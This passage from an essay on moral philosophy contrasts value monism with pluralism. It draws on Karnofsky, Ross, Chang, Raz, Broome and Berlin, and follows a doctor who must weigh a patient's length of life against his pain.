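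One could reply that someone who maximized correctly would avoid all this, since lying and neglecting friends usually do more harm than good. Karnofsky mostly agrees about the harm, but he doubts that the argument would persuade everyone who adopts the goal. He adds that spreading even a correct theory could make things worse by the theory's own standard, because millions of people might apply it badly.

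Karnofsky supports this with predictions rather than data. He thought the movement mostly avoided these problems because its members were moderate people with many values. One reader replied that effective altruists face more pressure to be moderate than to be extreme, since they want to be liked and don't want to seem strange. Later in 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's best-known supporters. Karnofsky then wrote that he was more worried about these dangers and would be less reassuring about them.

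A monist can accept most of his warning. People who may be wrong about the basic value, or about how to measure it, have reason to protect other things in case those turn out to matter. The doctor is a good example of what he fears, because she maximizes something easy to count that only roughly tracks what is good for her patient.

Karnofsky also says that honesty isn't only useful but "just good", and a strict monist can't agree unless honesty is the one basic value. On the monist's theory, someone who is certain that a lie would do more good should tell it. A monist who is rarely certain may behave much like a pluralist, but his friends might reasonably mind that his loyalty depends on its results. Robert Adams made a similar complaint about Augustine's rule that people should love their neighbors as a means of enjoying God.

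### Settling conflicts without a master value

Ross's theory of duty shows how people can resolve conflicts when no single value decides them all. He lists several prima facie duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. Each gives a real reason to act, though other duties can outweigh it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if that lets her help the victims of an accident. But the promise still matters, so she should feel some compunction and make it up to her friend.

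Ross doesn't think the act with the best results is always right. He imagines that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for another. He thinks it would be right to keep the promise, and that only a much larger difference could justify breaking it. He gives no complete ranking of duties, although he considers the duty not to harm people generally stronger than the duty to help them. When duties conflict, we have to judge the particular case, and he accepts that we can be mistaken.

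Thomas Nagel relied on a similar ability, which Aristotle called practical wisdom. Nagel says it shows itself in individual decisions over time and can't be reduced to general principles. Mason objects that this can sound like magical vision. Pluralists can make the ability less mysterious by explaining what someone with good judgment pays attention to.

One explanation is Chang's argument that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls a covering consideration. Suppose a philosophy department must choose between a highly original candidate who knows little about the history of the subject and an unoriginal one who knows slightly more. Philosophical talent includes both qualities, and the first candidate plainly has more of it. The department can see this without a unit that measures both originality and historical knowledge.

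Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, applies the idea to an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day but works sixteen and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. If human life simply outranked the pleasures of eating, she would be wrong to stop for dinner. Chang thinks the doctor has made no mistake, because what matters in her choice is a life that balances several values. Sometimes this makes a meal more important than the lives she could have saved in that time. Someone may think she should work a little longer, but few would demand the full twenty hours.

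The patient's family asked the other doctor to choose the treatment that is best for him, and length of life is only part of that. She could claim that the covering consideration is how long he will live, which would always favor the treatment that extends his life the most. But her answer would be correct only if the family had asked which treatment would keep him alive longest.

Mason thinks it is difficult for Chang to explain how a covering consideration determines the weights of its parts. The meaning of "martini" fixes a certain proportion of gin to vermouth, but nobody can settle how much pain a day of life is worth by defining "best for him". The covering consideration may also turn out to be a single basic value under another name. Chang replies that what matters varies from one choice to another, and that a covering consideration can bring several values together without replacing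 them. People can still disagree about the weights, but monists face much the same disagreement when they try to say how much pleasure or well-being a day contains.

Berlin offers less theory and more political advice. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he says the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering. He thinks the best a society can generally do is maintain a "precarious equilibrium" that keeps people out of desperate situations and intolerable choices. Within those limits, people can trade some liberty for some equality, or some justice for some mercy, depending on the circumstances.

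Berlin is better understood as giving extreme suffering a great deal of weight than as making its avoidance a master value. He says that priorities are "never final and absolute", and he allows that desperate situations may require terrible measures. If avoiding extreme suffering always came first, a government could spend everything it had on reducing the risk of it by tiny amounts, and never build a library. Giving suffering great weight would explain why the doctor should take her patient's pain seriously, without requiring her colleague to prevent every hour of discomfort.

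### Whether such choices are arbitrary

If no rule settles every conflict, critics may say that people are simply choosing what they like. Raz accepts that this is sometimes true. He thinks reasons often make several options acceptable without requiring any one of them, and a person then chooses what she wants. This seems harmless when choosing between a banana and a pear, but Mason doubts that it is good enough for moral choices, which people expect to be able to defend to one another.

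Chang distinguishes picking from plumping. A shopper who takes one of several identical tins of soup picks it, because she has equally good reason to take any of them. If two options were incomparable, she would have to plump for one, without even having reason to think that either would do. Chang thinks that many apparent cases of incomparability are really cases of parity, in which two things are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

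Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. She concludes that he must be comparable with Michelangelo too, because a small difference between two neighbors shouldn't make only one of them comparable with Mozart, but critics dispute that step.

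John Broome argues instead that apparent cases of incomparability are cases of vagueness. There may be no fact about which of two careers is better, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

None of these theories makes the longer treatment the only one the doctor could defend. If her two treatments are on a par, she may choose either. If the comparison is vague, it may also be vague which one she should choose. If they are incomparable, Chang thinks reasons give her no guidance.

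A strict ranking does have one practical advantage in keeping people from drifting. Raz's musician could give up a fine musical career for a slightly worse legal one, and later give that up for a musical career slightly worse than her first. Each move might seem acceptable, but she would end up worse off than she began. A medical team that changed its approach every morning could similarly put a patient through the painful treatment without gaining him any time.

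People can avoid this by sticking to a past decision, without ranking one value above everything else or promising to favor it in every later choice. Broome suggests that someone who chose music over a good legal career has already decided against a worse legal career, and should stick to that decision unless she is prepared to disown her earlier choice. Chang thinks that committing to an option can create new reasons to stay with it.

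A strict ranking can be arbitrary too. With one, the doctor knows what to do in every case, but someone had to decide to put length of life first, and her colleague could just as consistently put comfort first. If neither can say why one good should always take priority, following a ranking consistently doesn't make their choices any better justified.

A pluralist doctor can usually say more about a particular choice. She can point to how much pain the patient is in, how long he might live, and whether his brother is on the way. If she chooses differently for two patients, she should be able to name a relevant difference between them or admit that either treatment would have been acceptable for both. When these reasons don't settle the choice, she still has a good reason not to decide by her own preference, because the patient has to live through the days that follow.
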